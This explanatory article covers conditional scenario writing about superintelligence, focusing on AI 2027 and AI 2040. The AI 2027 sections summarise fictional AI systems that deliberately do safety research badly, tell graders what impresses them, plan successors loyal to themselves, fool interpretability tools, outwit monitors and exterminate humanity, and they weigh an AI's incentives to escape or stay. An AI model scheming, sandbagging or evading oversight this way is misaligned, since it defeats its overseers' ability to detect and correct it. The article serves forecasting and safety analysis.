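# Conditional scenarios of misaligned or misused superintelligence: how they are written, which variables steer them, and how far they can be trusted

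## What a conditional scenario is

A conditional scenario is an account of the future that fixes the value of one uncertain feature of the world, called the key variable, and traces what would follow. For example, a writer might assume that AI systems go from human ability to something far beyond it within a year, and then work out, month by month, what companies, governments and the systems themselves would do. A branch point is a moment in the account at which a different value or decision leads to a different path. For example, a committee might vote on whether to shut down an AI system that has behaved suspiciously, with the rest of the story depending on the result.

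Researchers who study the dangers of very advanced AI write conditional scenarios partly because ordinary forecasting has so little evidence to draw on. Forecasters normally start from a base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past. Convergence Analysis, an AI strategy research group, points out that there is no base rate for humanity coming safely through the arrival of AI this powerful. The group also cites a tournament in which subject experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, argued for months without converging on the risks of AI. A conditional scenario avoids part of this problem, because two people who disagree about how likely a fast jump in AI capability is may still agree about what would follow from it.

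### The basic terms

Superintelligence means AI that is much better than the best humans at every cognitive task, including chemistry, military strategy and negotiation. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because it can only play chess. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating AI research to superintelligence, and its speed is how much capability increases per unit of time. Speed affects who can respond in time. A parliament that needs two years to pass a law can act during a ten-year takeoff, but a one-year takeoff would be over before the law passed.

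Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend. In *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo (2021) imagines a mild case in which a company trains a chatbot to maximise the average length of its conversations, and the chatbot starts stalling to keep people talking. In his story, the developers notice at once and change the training. The severe case is AI takeover, in which AI systems gain effective control of the world against humans' wishes.

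Misuse means that people use an obedient AI system to do grave harm or seize power. For example, a terrorist might have it design a pathogen. Because the system does what its user wants, solving misalignment would not prevent misuse, and a more obedient system might well be more useful to the terrorist.

Oversight is the ability of people inside or outside a developer to see what its systems do and to stop them. An engineer has oversight if she can read the log of an AI system's actions as it works and cut its network access. If she reads the log a week late, she can see what the system did, but it is too late to stop it. A lead is the time by which the leading developer or country is ahead of the next. A lead affects oversight because a company three months ahead has at most three months for extra safety tests before a rival catches up.

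### From nuclear war to oil to AI

The method comes from nuclear strategy. Mitchell's *Scenario Planning for the Twenty-first-Century Military Strategist* credits Herman Kahn of the RAND Corporation, an American defence think tank, with refining it after the Second World War. FARSIGHT's *The Eccentric World of Herman Kahn* describes his war scenarios as including estimates of casualties and accounts of how survivors would live and rebuild. Kahn later directed the Hudson Institute, another think tank. *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies* (Fosbrook, 2017) recounts how he offered the technique from there to large companies whose planners had begun to distrust forecasts that extended past trends. Pierre Wack and Ted Newland, planners at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell, joined a Hudson exercise in 1967, according to *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a history of Shell's scenarios. Shell adopted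 the method in 1971, and the 1973 oil crisis made it famous.

The best-known early conditional scenario about AI is the essay that Kokotajlo, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, posted in August 2021. He wrote a history of 2022, conditioned on it (treated it as having happened), wrote a history of 2023, and so on. He complained that most stories are written backwards from an ending the author has already chosen, while reality runs forwards. He also wanted more detail than discussions of growth rates and takeoff speeds usually gave. He found the work uncomfortable, and at several points he kept an implausible event because he could think of nothing better. He expected the real world to diverge from his account quickly. The account matched it in many respects, though *Introducing AI 2027* lists several events that he misdated.

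### The parts of a conditional scenario

Shell's oil scenarios of September 1972 are a good example because Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, explained the reasoning behind them. The table breaks one family of these scenarios into six parts, alongside an invented AI scenario with the same structure.

| Part | Shell's shortage scenarios (1972) | An AI scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Demand for oil grows every year and spare capacity is running out | Several companies use AI for part of their research; the foremost has a lead of three months |
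| Fixed value of a variable | Producer governments will not raise output to match demand | Takeoff lasts one year |
| First consequence | Supply falls short and prices rise substantially by the end of 1975 | New systems arrive faster than staff can test them |
| Actors' responses | Consuming countries rely on private enterprise, intervene, or find no solution | Rivals shorten their own tests; a government demands access |
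| Observable signs | Reserves shrink relative to yearly production; oil ministers talk of leaving crude in the ground | The share of research done without human help climbs |
| End state | Where nobody finds a solution, an energy crisis | Systems that nobody can stop, or a halt in time |

Most of the work in writing a scenario goes into figuring out what the actors will do. Wack's team worked out what each oil-producing country would want. Iran's reserves would start to fall within about five years, so Iran would stop expanding production and press for higher prices. Saudi Arabia had ample reserves, but under most assumptions it would soon earn more than it could usefully spend, and inflation would erode whatever it saved. No country had both ample reserves and a large need for revenue, so the team concluded that the producers would not supply the extra oil. Such reasoning is a far stronger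 basis for a scenario than a bare assumption. Shell's earlier scenarios had only put different numbers on obvious uncertainties such as growth and taxes, and senior managers could not act on them.

Working through the responses can also reveal developments that nobody had in mind at the start. In *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, Kokotajlo gave the writer Jasmine Sun an example from a tabletop exercise, a game in which people play the actors in a scenario and choose their moves. Some players had their superhuman AI systems design reliable lie detectors. Two rival governments could then test whether each other's leaders were keeping a treaty, which made a treaty worth signing. The player playing the president also tested his own officials for loyalty, and a coup and a countercoup followed.

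The observable signs let a reader check a scenario before its end. Shell's planners had tentatively dated the shock to 1975, but it came in the autumn of 1973, so their reasoning about producers held up better than their date. By Wack's own count, no more than a third of the company's critical decision centres acted on the scenarios in the months after he presented them. Wack also had a stake in how the scenarios were judged, and *Ghost in a Shell* describes the story of Shell's foresight as partly a myth that he and his followers built up afterwards. It interprets the scenarios as, among other things, a means of persuading Western governments to see the oil market as Shell did.

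### Forecast, scenario, threat model and plan

People often mistake a scenario for one of three other things. Suppose the worry is that a company loses control of the AI systems that do its research.

A forecast gives the probability of an event, such as a 10% chance that it happens before 2030, and one can score a forecaster over many such questions. A scenario describes a sequence of events and may have no probability attached. For example, a company hands its experiments over to its AI systems in March, a tester reports in June that the systems have falsified results, and the directors overrule her in July. Convergence Analysis uses a more minimal definition, in which a scenario is a set of parameters with a particular value for each, and the narrative is optional.

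A threat model describes one causal route to a catastrophe, without the dates and characters of a scenario. For example, people might reward AI systems for work they cannot fully check, the systems might learn to make bad work look good, and each generation might help train the next. Hundreds of different scenarios could follow that route. Convergence Analysis uses the term "theory of victory" for the hopeful counterpart, which describes a route by which humanity avoids the catastrophe.

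A plan is a path that somebody recommends, such as having outside inspectors examine the systems before the company hands over its experiments. Plans are the easiest of these to confuse with scenarios, because an author can write a plan as a story with dates. Kokotajlo told Sun that his team meant to present a set of recommendations this way, as another branch of *AI 2027*, their best-known scenario. A reader who misses the change of purpose will mistake the recommendations for predictions, or think the authors want an outcome they fear.

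### How likely a path is

A scenario strings many events together, and the probability of the whole string follows a rule that intuition handles badly. The conditional probability of B given A is the share of the cases containing A that also contain B. Imagine 100 equally likely futures. Takeoff is fast in 40 of them, and in 20 of those 40 two countries race each other. The probability of a race given a fast takeoff is 20/40, or 50%. The probability of both together is 20%, and the chain rule gives the same answer:

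P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) = 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2

To find the probability of a longer path, multiply the probabilities of its steps, each estimated on the assumption that all the earlier steps have happened. If a path has ten steps and each has a 90% probability, there is only about a 35% chance that all ten happen, even though each step looks nearly safe to assume. With twenty such steps, the chance falls to 12%.

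Shell's planners used this arithmetic to challenge their own managers. They wrote a scenario in which oil stayed plentiful, and Wack named it "three miracles" because it required three of them. One was that every oil province would yield the reserves the scenario needed, although Shell's exploration staff gave each a 30% chance of doing so. If the finds were independent, the chance of success in just three provinces would be 2.7%.

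Events in an AI scenario are seldom independent, though. A rival state may be unlikely in general to steal a company's most advanced system, but quite likely to do so once it is racing against the company's own state. Critics can therefore underestimate a scenario's probability if they multiply the general probability of each step instead of its probability given the earlier steps.

Even if a path is unlikely, its ending may not be, because many paths can lead to the same ending. Suppose a fast takeoff has a 40% chance of happening and a 50% chance of ending in catastrophe if it does, while a slow takeoff has a 60% chance of happening and a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe. The total risk of catastrophe is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1, or 26%. The 50% and the 10% are conditional forecasts, which are probabilities of one event given that another happens. Conditional scenarios help readers judge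 these forecasts, but not the 40%, because a scenario can be right about the consequences of a fast takeoff even if one never happens.

The chances of surviving each year multiply in the same way, because humanity has to get through every one. Convergence Analysis calculates that a constant 1% chance of catastrophe per year compounds to about 63% over a century. An ending in which the world survives the takeoff but still faces a small yearly risk is therefore much less happy than it sounds, unless that risk keeps falling.

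### Exploring and predicting

Kahn and Anthony Wiener wrote that the scenario "is not used as a predictive device" in Hudson Institute's *The Use of Scenarios*, a chapter of their book *The Year 2000* (1967). They wanted scenarios to make analysts face details that are easy to skip in abstract argument, and they warned against considering only the most probable course, because many real events would have looked implausible beforehand. Shell's planners held the same view; according to Harvard Business Review (2013), their method "has never really been about predicting the future". On this approach, a set of exploratory scenarios fails when events catch its readers unprepared, and even a scenario that its writers disbelieve can be useful. "Three miracles" was useful because it made managers see how much had to go right for business to continue as usual.

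Kokotajlo told Sun that most fiction aims to entertain or to prove a point, and that he thinks it valuable "to at least try to actually just predict what's going to happen". His scenarios are best guesses with dates, so anyone can compare them with the news. He acknowledges that the chance of any of them coming true in every detail is extremely small, and expects broad similarities instead. In 2021 he asked anyone who later criticized him for the differences to produce an equally detailed account of their own from that year.

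The two purposes lead writers to make different choices. A writer who is predicting picks the most likely event at each step, so the finished scenario tends to contain no surprises. But if there is a 10% chance of a major surprise each year, the chance of at least one in ten years is 65%. Wack found that the surprise-free scenario rarely happens. He still included one in the set, because managers were likely to reject the whole set if no scenario in it matched their own expectations.

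## AI 2027: a fast capability jump and one decision to race or slow down

Kokotajlo's next long scenario, *AI 2027* (2025), written with Alexander and colleagues, was also an attempt to predict the future. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, from mid-2025 until its AI systems become superintelligent. The key variable is the speed of takeoff, which the scenario sets at less than a year. In October 2027 a committee must decide whether the company should keep using a system that may be misaligned. If the committee votes to continue, nearly everyone is dead by the end of 2030. If it votes to slow down, a small group of humans stays in control.

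### How the authors wrote it

Kokotajlo had by then left OpenAI. He wrote the scenario with the forecaster Eli Lifland, the AI safety researcher Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, a Harvard student who worked on the forecasts of computing power and security. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their drafts to make them more engaging. They published the scenario on 3 April 2025, more than a year after Lifland's first draft.

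Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote AI 2027 one period at a time, as he had written his 2021 scenario, until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the result and started again. Along the way they ran about 25 tabletop exercises and collected comments from more than 100 people. This method led to the catastrophic Race ending, which is therefore their best guess. They wrote the Slowdown ending afterwards by assuming that humans stay in control and asking how that would most likely come about, starting from the same committee meeting.

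*AI 2027* also has research supplements on computing power, timelines, takeoff, security and the goals AI systems might have. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview released in August 2026, Lifland said the story was only partly based on the forecasts. The forecasts of computing power went straight into the story. The timelines and takeoff forecasts came later, when moving the dates would have meant rewriting much of the text, so they mostly explained the authors' reasoning, although the takeoff forecast did affect the spacing of the milestones. The year 2027 came from Kokotajlo's judgement in 2024. He thought AI systems were already good at most things except long tasks, and that far more training on long tasks might be enough to fix that.

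AI 2027 gave 2027 as the mode, or single most likely year, for the arrival of superhuman AI. The authors' medians, the years by which they thought it would more likely than not have arrived, were later. Suppose a forecaster gives 2026 a 10% chance, 2027 17%, 2028 13%, 2029 9% and 2030 7%, and spreads the remaining 44% thinly over later years. Her most likely year is 2027, but her total only passes 50% in 2030, and she gives a 73% chance that the event comes after 2027. At publication, Kokotajlo's median for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly all human cognitive work, was 2028, and Lifland's was around 2031. In November 2025, because so many readers had missed the distinction, the authors added a note about it near the top of the website.

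They were even less attached to the details. They chose what they thought most likely on large questions, such as whether the systems would be misaligned and whether the government would get involved, but on smaller ones they chose something specific because the story needed it. Lifland recalled giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals their AI system ends up with. He also thought they had probably included too few wild events, which is the usual weakness of a scenario that takes the most likely step each time.

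*Thoughts on AI 2027*, a commentary by one author at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of superintelligence, links this lack of surprises to the scenario's early date. It argues that wars, chip tariffs and strict new laws can delay AI by years, while a lucky breakthrough can save only a limited amount of time, so a scenario without surprises will tend to have AI advance too quickly.

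### From a multiplier of 1.5 to one of 50

The AI R&D progress multiplier drives the story. It measures how many times faster a company improves its algorithms with AI help than without it. A multiplier of 1.5 means that the company makes as much algorithmic progress in a week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it. The measure includes time spent waiting for experiments to finish, so an AI that writes code 100 times faster than a human does not give a multiplier of 100.

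| Date in the story | OpenBrain's systems | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 solves well-specified coding problems quickly but fails at long tasks | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 nearly matches the best human research engineers | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 codes better than the best humans, and faster and more cheaply | 4 |
| June 2027 | Copies of Agent-3 run most of the research, and most staff can no longer contribute | 10 |
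| August 2027 | AI systems dominate the research | 25 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human | 50 |

OpenBrain trains its systems to be good at AI research, because each one can then help build the next. Thousands of copies of Agent-2 help produce two breakthroughs. The first is a training loop in which the company lets a model think for a long time, use tools and consult other copies, keeps the best results, and trains a new model to reach them quickly. It then repeats the process with the new model. The second breakthrough, which AI 2027 calls "neuralese", lets a model reason in long lists of numbers instead of written words. Each word-sized unit of text carries about 17 bits of information, and neuralese might carry over a thousand times more. However, the staff can no longer find out what the model is thinking by reading its notes.

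In March 2027 OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which AI 2027 equates to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times human speed. This labour raises the multiplier only to 4, because research also needs chips to run experiments and what AI 2027 calls research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and making sense of the results. In a later version of the model, according to AXRP, even unlimited coding labour gives a multiplier of only about 15.

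The next increase therefore depends on research taste. Since coding now takes little effort, OpenBrain can build elaborate exercises that give a thousand copies chips and a research problem to work on together. Better taste gets more out of every experiment, so it raises the multiplier even when the number of chips stays the same. By September, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 are thinking at about 50 times human speed. They make a year's worth of algorithmic progress each week, limited by the shortage of chips for experiments.

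The multiplier of 50 can mislead in two ways. First, it covers only algorithms, which AI 2027 credits with about half of normal AI progress. The other half comes from adding computing power, which continues at its usual pace, so a multiplier of 10 speeds up overall progress only about fivefold. Second, the multiplier is relative to what humans could do at the same time, so progress can be slow despite a very high multiplier as the easy discoveries run out.

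AI 2027 mostly extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores up to the end of 2026. The pace it describes for 2027 is roughly the authors' median guess, and they think events could plausibly run up to about five times slower or faster. The climb from a capable research engineer to something better than all humans at everything could therefore take anywhere from ten weeks to five years. If it took five years, two elections and several rounds of legislation could take place in that time, and the committee meeting would be very different.

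### The takeoff forecast and its weakest number

The takeoff supplement starts with the superhuman coder of March 2027. The next milestones are a superhuman AI researcher in August, an AI researcher vastly better than any human in November, and superintelligence in December. The authors estimate each gap in two steps. They ask how long human researchers would need to get from one milestone to the next without AI help, and then divide by the multiplier:

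time between milestones = human-only years ÷ multiplier

In the AXRP interview, Lifland gave an example from memory. If humans would need three years to get from the superhuman coder to the superhuman researcher, and the coder makes research five times faster, the gap shrinks to about seven months. Later steps can take less time even if they are harder. A step that would take humans ten years takes about ten weeks if research is 50 times faster.

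The multipliers had some evidence behind them, from the supplement's own calculations and from surveys that asked, for instance, how much research would slow down if a company had a tenth of the chips for its experiments. There was far less evidence for the human-only years. No one has watched human researchers get from a superhuman coder to superintelligence, and it is hard even to phrase the question for a survey. Kokotajlo had some ideas about a few of the gaps, and Lifland extrapolated them to the rest, which he called the biggest weakness of the method. It is a serious weakness because the length of takeoff is proportional to these guesses, so if the human-only years are three times too low, takeoff takes three times as long. The supplement also assumed that the company gets no additional chips during takeoff, which makes the estimated takeoff slower.

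The authors have since replaced this method with one that asks whether AI progress feeds on itself strongly enough to accelerate. It uses two quantities. M is how many factors of ten of extra research effort a company gets when its software becomes ten times more efficient. β is how many factors of ten of accumulated research it needs to make its software ten times more efficient. If S is the accumulated research and the number of chips stays fixed, the growth of S is proportional to

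S^(M/β)

Growth keeps accelerating if M is larger than β, but the percentage gains shrink over time if M is smaller. For example, suppose M is 1 and β is 2. A tenfold gain in efficiency then requires a hundred times as much accumulated research but brings only ten times as much effort, so growth slows. The estimate of β comes from the history of AI progress, and the estimate of M comes partly from surveys of how much better the best researchers at AI companies are than typical ones.

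At the time of the interview, Lifland's median estimate for the time from an automated coder to superintelligence was two years, and his 80th percentile was ten years or a bit more. *AI 2027* takes nine months, starting from a coder that meets a higher standard. Lifland still considers a fast takeoff plausible, and more so if the coder arrives early. An early arrival would suggest that AI systems need relatively little computing power and research to improve, which would probably also be true of the later steps. The scenario's fast takeoff therefore follows partly from its early date, and a reader who expects automated coding in the late 2030s should also expect a slower takeoff.

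### The road to the vote

In mid-2026 the leading Chinese developer, a fictional company called DeepCent, is about six months behind OpenBrain. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal Agent-2's weights, the file of numbers that contains everything a model has learned. The theft speeds up DeepCent's research. The company has far fewer chips than OpenBrain and progresses at half its pace, but by August it is only two months behind.

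At a multiplier of 50, OpenBrain would make more than eight years' worth of ordinary algorithmic progress in two months, if enough discoveries remained. Everyone in the story who argues against stopping relies on this point.

Meanwhile the systems become less trustworthy. Training mostly rewards success at difficult tasks. A small part rewards honesty, but where answers are hard to check, the graders cannot tell honest claims from ones that only look honest. Agent-3 learns to produce whatever impresses its supervisors. Agent-4's goals are to continue its research and gain influence. It recognizes that OpenBrain has different goals, sabotages some of the safety research, and plans to design its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 instead of the company.

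The safety team has three pieces of evidence by September:

- Adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves their performance on some safety research. Noise ought to make a system worse, so Agent-4 may have been putting effort into doing the work badly.
- Detectors that read the model's internal activity, a little like brain scans, find it thinking about deception and AI takeover while it is working on unrelated tasks.
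- The team has deliberately built misaligned models to test its methods, and the methods fail to correct or expose them.

None of this evidence is conclusive. The detectors often raise false alarms, and the experiments with misaligned models only show that the team would probably miss a scheming system if it had one. AI 2027 also considers it very plausible that nobody would catch Agent-4, in which case there would be no evidence to debate and no vote.

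A whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*, and in the uproar the government sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders. The worried researchers ask it to stop all use of Agent-4. Their opponents reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is two months behind. The committee votes 6–4 to continue in the Race ending and 6–4 to slow down in the Slowdown ending.

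### If the committee votes to race

OpenBrain applies a few quick fixes, which make the warning signs disappear without changing what Agent-4 wants. Agent-4 becomes more careful and designs Agent-5 with the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. By November 2027 OpenBrain is using Agent-5 internally, and the older models meant to monitor it are either too weak to understand it or on its side. Agent-5 builds a tool for reading AI thoughts that gives correct results in every test case but falsely reports that Agent-5's own thoughts are harmless.

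China, now three months behind and frightened by its own researchers' warnings about misalignment, offers large concessions for a pause. The President refuses because America is winning. By December, senior officials talk to Agent-5 for hours every day and would find losing it painful. Kokotajlo and colleagues consider December the last month in which humans had a real chance of keeping control, although nothing has visibly gone wrong.

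During 2028 Agent-5 persuades the American military that China is building terrifying new weapons, while DeepCent's AI makes the same case in Beijing. Both governments set up special economic zones where AI systems can build factories without the usual permits, and by the end of the year the zones are producing a million robots a month. In 2029 the two countries agree to replace their AI systems with a jointly designed one, Consensus-1, which is supposed to serve everybody but instead serves the two misaligned AI systems that design it. Poverty and most diseases disappear, and people conclude that the worriers were wrong. In mid-2030, when humans become an obstacle to its expansion, Consensus-1 kills almost all of them with biological weapons.

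The two-year wait puzzled AXRP's interviewer, Daniel Filan. Lifland replied that a system in such a secure position loses little by waiting until it can run the physical economy without people. He was less sure about the extinction in the last chapter than about the loss of control before it. He put the chance that a misaligned AI in control would kill everyone below 50%, because keeping humans alive would require very little of it.

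### If the committee votes to slow down

OpenBrain keeps Agent-4 running at first but locks the memory that its copies share, so half a million of them have to message each other in English, which weaker models can read. The company brings in several dozen outside researchers, who isolate older versions of Agent-4 and ask each one the same questions about its past work. The isolated copies cannot agree on a story, so their answers contradict each other. The contradictions convince the leadership, and OpenBrain switches Agent-4 off.

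Agent-4's replacement, Safer-1, reasons in English. It is still misaligned, but the staff can read its thoughts and would notice any substantial plotting. However, it gives a multiplier of only 20, while Agent-4 had reached 70. To protect the American lead, the President uses the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over private industry, to close the AI projects of the five companies trailing OpenBrain and transfer most of their chips to it. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20% to 50%, but DeepCent still catches up by December.

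OpenBrain's researchers then train many models, read their reasoning and correct the training each time, until they arrive at Safer-2, which is aligned. With five times DeepCent's computing power, the company regains a small lead, and in April 2028 it builds a superintelligence, Safer-4. The researchers suspect they have one chance to get this right and would like more time, but they do not get it. China, afraid of falling behind, has used an untested alignment method that does not work.

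The two countries build robot armies in this ending too. In July 2028 DeepCent's AI secretly offers to betray China in exchange for a share of the resources in space. Safer-4 accepts and reports the whole conversation to the White House. The public sees a peace treaty, which Consensus-1 enforces. In 2030 a bloodless coup that the AI systems have planned for years topples the Chinese government, and the world comes under a federation that America effectively controls. Most people are rich, but real power belongs to whoever directs the AI systems, starting with a committee of ten to twenty executives and officials.

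### What the vote changes

In both branches, takeoff is fast, the theft has already happened, and China's AI is misaligned. The US and China both hand their factories and weapons to AI systems, which negotiate a treaty with each other, bypassing people. A vote to slow down delays superintelligence by only about four months, from December 2027 to April 2028.

The important difference between the two endings is whether the American system is aligned when it becomes too powerful to stop. The vote to slow down gives the researchers a few months, more colleagues and a model whose thoughts they can read, and AI 2027 assumes that this is enough. If alignment took five years, the same vote would lead to something close to the Race ending, slightly delayed. The comparison therefore mostly tests whether a short pause helps if alignment turns out to be fairly easy. It cannot show what a slower takeoff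 would do, because neither branch has one.

"AI 2027" names another variable that could matter as much as the vote, namely whether the systems that first automate AI research still reason in mostly honest English. If they do, people would notice misalignment much more easily, and "AI 2027" says its whole story would be "importantly different and more optimistic". In the Slowdown ending, OpenBrain regains this advantage after having lost it.

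### Does the Slowdown ending need too much luck?

The MIRI commentator considers the Race ending the only realistic one and says the Slowdown ending contains "wildly optimistic miracles". One is that Agent-4 lets the company switch it off. He argues that a system that clever would have read scenarios like this one and would have escaped from OpenBrain's data centres or prepared to retaliate. Another is that political leaders take misalignment seriously, when their instinct would be to ask for better management. He also expects that a country that stopped to rebuild its models would lose its place in the race, and he finds it hard to believe that an administration in control of superhuman AI would run a fair election.

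Lifland concedes part of this. He told AXRP that the team spent some time trying to write a good ending in which a two- or three-month delay was not enough to solve alignment, but could not find one that seemed realistic, because it required far more cooperation between governments than they could believe. In the published ending, OpenBrain never has enough time to be confident in its methods, but they happen to work. The authors had also said from the start that they were not recommending the Slowdown ending.

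Lifland defended the scenario's assumption that Agent-4 would stay at the company rather than escape. He explained that a few companies own most of the chips, so an escaped copy would have few chips to run on and would soon fall behind the systems that stayed. It might also get caught, which would turn people against it. By staying, Agent-4 can gain control of the company and then of the government that relies on it. He thought the best argument for escape was that Agent-4 might be unable to align its own successor. In that case, waiting would only lead to its replacement, so it would have little to lose by escaping.

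Filan asked Lifland why, if alignment is so hard for humans, Agent-4 manages it on its first attempt in the Race ending. Lifland's main answer was that Agent-4 puts perhaps a thousand times more high-quality thinking into the problem. It might also be easier for a system to pass on goals it already has than for people to give it different ones. Both are reasonable guesses, but nobody has tested either on systems of this kind. The Race ending therefore also depends on a fortunate technical result, in this case one that favors the AI.

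### Is the timelines model well grounded?

The timelines supplement forecasts when the superhuman coder will arrive. It builds on work by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR records how long software tasks take skilled humans, then finds the task length at which an AI system succeeds half the time, called the system's time horizon. Time horizons had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2024, and about every four months since.

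The forecast depends heavily on how this trend continues. Lifland gave a 45% chance to steady doubling, 45% to doublings that get faster and faster, and 10% to a slowdown. His case for acceleration is that an AI system will eventually beat humans at tasks of every length, which means an infinite time horizon, and steady doubling can never reach that. He also thinks a system able to do a hundred-year task has few skills left to learn before it can do a five-hundred-year one.

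The forecast depends heavily on how fast the doublings accelerate. If the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 90% as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 4 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 40 months. If each takes 95% as long, they need 80 months. Lifland said the team set this ratio at 0.9 in the original model because it seemed roughly reasonable.

The best-known criticism of the model came from titotal, a pseudonymous critic. According to Lifland, titotal found real problems, some of which led the team to change the model, but was too dismissive of this kind of forecasting in general. Another critic, Peter Johnson, had found problems earlier. The most instructive error was the model's assumption that if AI makes research twice as fast, software improves twice as fast as it used to. Research gets harder as the easy discoveries run out, so a company with a multiplier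 of 2 may progress at less than twice its old pace. The mistake made the model's date for automated coding too early. In July 2025 the team announced changes that made their median a year and a half later, and in December they corrected a graph that they had generated wrongly.

Filan's more basic objection was that someone with different intuitions could choose numbers that fit past data equally well and get an infinite time horizon in 2045. Lifland agreed that such forecasts depend on the forecaster's intuitions, and said this was unavoidable until researchers find a trend that more of them are willing to extrapolate.

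That large concession means the model shows that 2027 was possible on certain assumptions, but gives little independent reason to favour the date, which Kokotajlo had chosen before the model existed. His own median for AGI had moved to about 2030 by the time of the interview. The rest of the story is less affected, because a reader can move the superhuman coder to 2032 and still ask what a theft of weights or an ambiguous warning would lead to. The reader should then also allow for a slower takeoff, for the reason Lifland gave.

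### Are one company and one rival enough?

OpenBrain stands in for the whole American industry, with its competitors three to nine months behind. The MIRI commentator calls this "very wrong". He writes that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are close together, and that ideas keep spreading between them as researchers change jobs, publish papers and talk at parties. He objects much less to DeepCent standing in for the Chinese industry, because he expects the Chinese government to bring its developers together anyway.

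AI 2027 has leads growing once the best AI systems speed up their owners' research. Lifland was less committed to this in the AXRP interview. He recalled that when the team began in early 2024, OpenAI seemed to be ahead, and they assumed it would stay ahead. By publication the race looked closer, but changing the scenario to match would have affected every chapter. He now thinks a close race is more likely, and that the team could have foreseen it from how evenly computing power was spreading among the companies.

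In a closer race, companies would probably release their systems sooner, so the public and the government would have a better idea of what AI could do. It would also be harder for one small group to take control, because rival companies could check each other. But companies would face more pressure to cut corners, since each would be racing its close rivals as well as China. Some companies might have aligned systems while others had misaligned ones. Lifland also suspected that the government might still pick a favourite, which could then crush its competitors.

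The committee would lose the most influence from the change. Its vote matters so much because OpenBrain is the only company at the frontier. If three companies were within a few weeks of each other, a 6–4 vote to slow down at one of them would mainly decide which of the other two went first, unless the government could stop all three.

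## AI 2040: Plan A: fixing how governments respond

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the non-profit behind *AI 2027*, released *AI 2040*, a scenario in which governments stop every company at once. Its key variable is how the US government responds to the approach of superintelligence. In the main storyline, that response is Plan A, a deal in which America and China slow AI development and inspect each other's data centres. The deal delays superintelligence until 2040. Without it, AI would fully automate AI research in 2030 and superintelligence would follow within about a year. Thomas Larsen, who led the project, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that he wanted the transition to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

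Larsen and his five co-authors recommend Plan A but do not expect governments to adopt it. They intend the scenario to predict what would happen if governments did. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who helped with the writing, explains that America makes only good choices in the story, while other countries behave naturally and try to thwart America when they have reason to. Objecting that no president would sign the deal therefore does not challenge the predictions, but showing that China could secretly build superintelligence three years after signing would seriously challenge them.

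According to *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's survey of responses, Richard Ngo complained that it was hard to tell which parts of the plan were goals and which were there for realism, even though he had helped improve the drafts. Larsen pointed him to a supplement that separates the two.

### Five plans for 2029

In the story, AI is the biggest issue in the 2028 presidential election, and the winner carries out one of five plans. Kokotajlo described the choice as a flowchart in a Lawfare podcast interview. A president who refuses to race China through the automation of AI research can look for a deal. A president who wants to race, or sees no alternative, must decide whether to slow down at least a little for safety, and choosing not to slow down leads to Plan D.

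Eli Lifland estimated how most of the plans would turn out, and five of the authors estimated how likely each plan was to happen. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) collects these estimates. Plan C has a stronger variant, C+.

| Plan | What America does | Length of takeoff | Chance of avoiding AI takeover | Chance of a great future | Odds that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | Seeks a worldwide halt to frontier development | No estimate | No estimate | No estimate | No separate estimate |
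| A | Agrees a slowdown that both sides can verify | 6 years | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B | Sabotages China's projects and spends the extra lead on safety | 2–3 years | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+ | Slows its own companies by regulation | 1.5 years | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C | Leaves the leading company to spend part of its lead on safety | 1.1 years | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D | Lets the companies race | 1 year | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

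Takeoff here means the period from an AI that automates coding to one that could take over. The forecasts in the two outcome columns assume that America attempts the plan from early 2029. Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of an 80,000 Hours podcast interview with Kokotajlo gives slightly higher odds, 5–20%, for Plan A "or something like it".

Plan D requires no decision. The president promises light regulation, the companies put at least 1% of their resources into safety, and AI software research accelerates from 5 times its 2026 speed in early 2030 to 10,000 times in early 2031. The story then follows the Race ending of AI 2027. All five authors who gave odds consider Plan D the most likely plan.

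In Plan C, the president tries for a deal first, but China insists on checking American compliance itself and Washington will not admit Chinese inspectors. The leading company pauses briefly, until its competitors catch up. In Plan B, the president merges the major American companies into one project, while cyberattacks on China escalate to physical sabotage. By 2031 the president must choose between handing control to the AI systems and escalating towards war.

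Plan S stops frontier development indefinitely. Existing models keep running, but governments ban research into better algorithms, which becomes as taboo as human cloning. Larsen and his co-authors think Plan S might be better than Plan A. They still recommend Plan A because they expect even a well-run shutdown to collapse within a decade or so, after which the race would restart with less alignment research done.

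The plans are different values of one variable, the strength of the government response, if strength means how much time the response gains. If it meant force, Plan B would rank above Plan A, but much of Plan B's force goes into fighting China, and its takeoff lasts at most half as long. Plan A also gives safety research far more resources. Lifland estimates that safety research gets 100 billion H100-years of computing power (the H100 is an Nvidia AI chip) and a million researcher-years in Plan A, compared with 500,000 H100-years and 200 researcher-years in Plan D.

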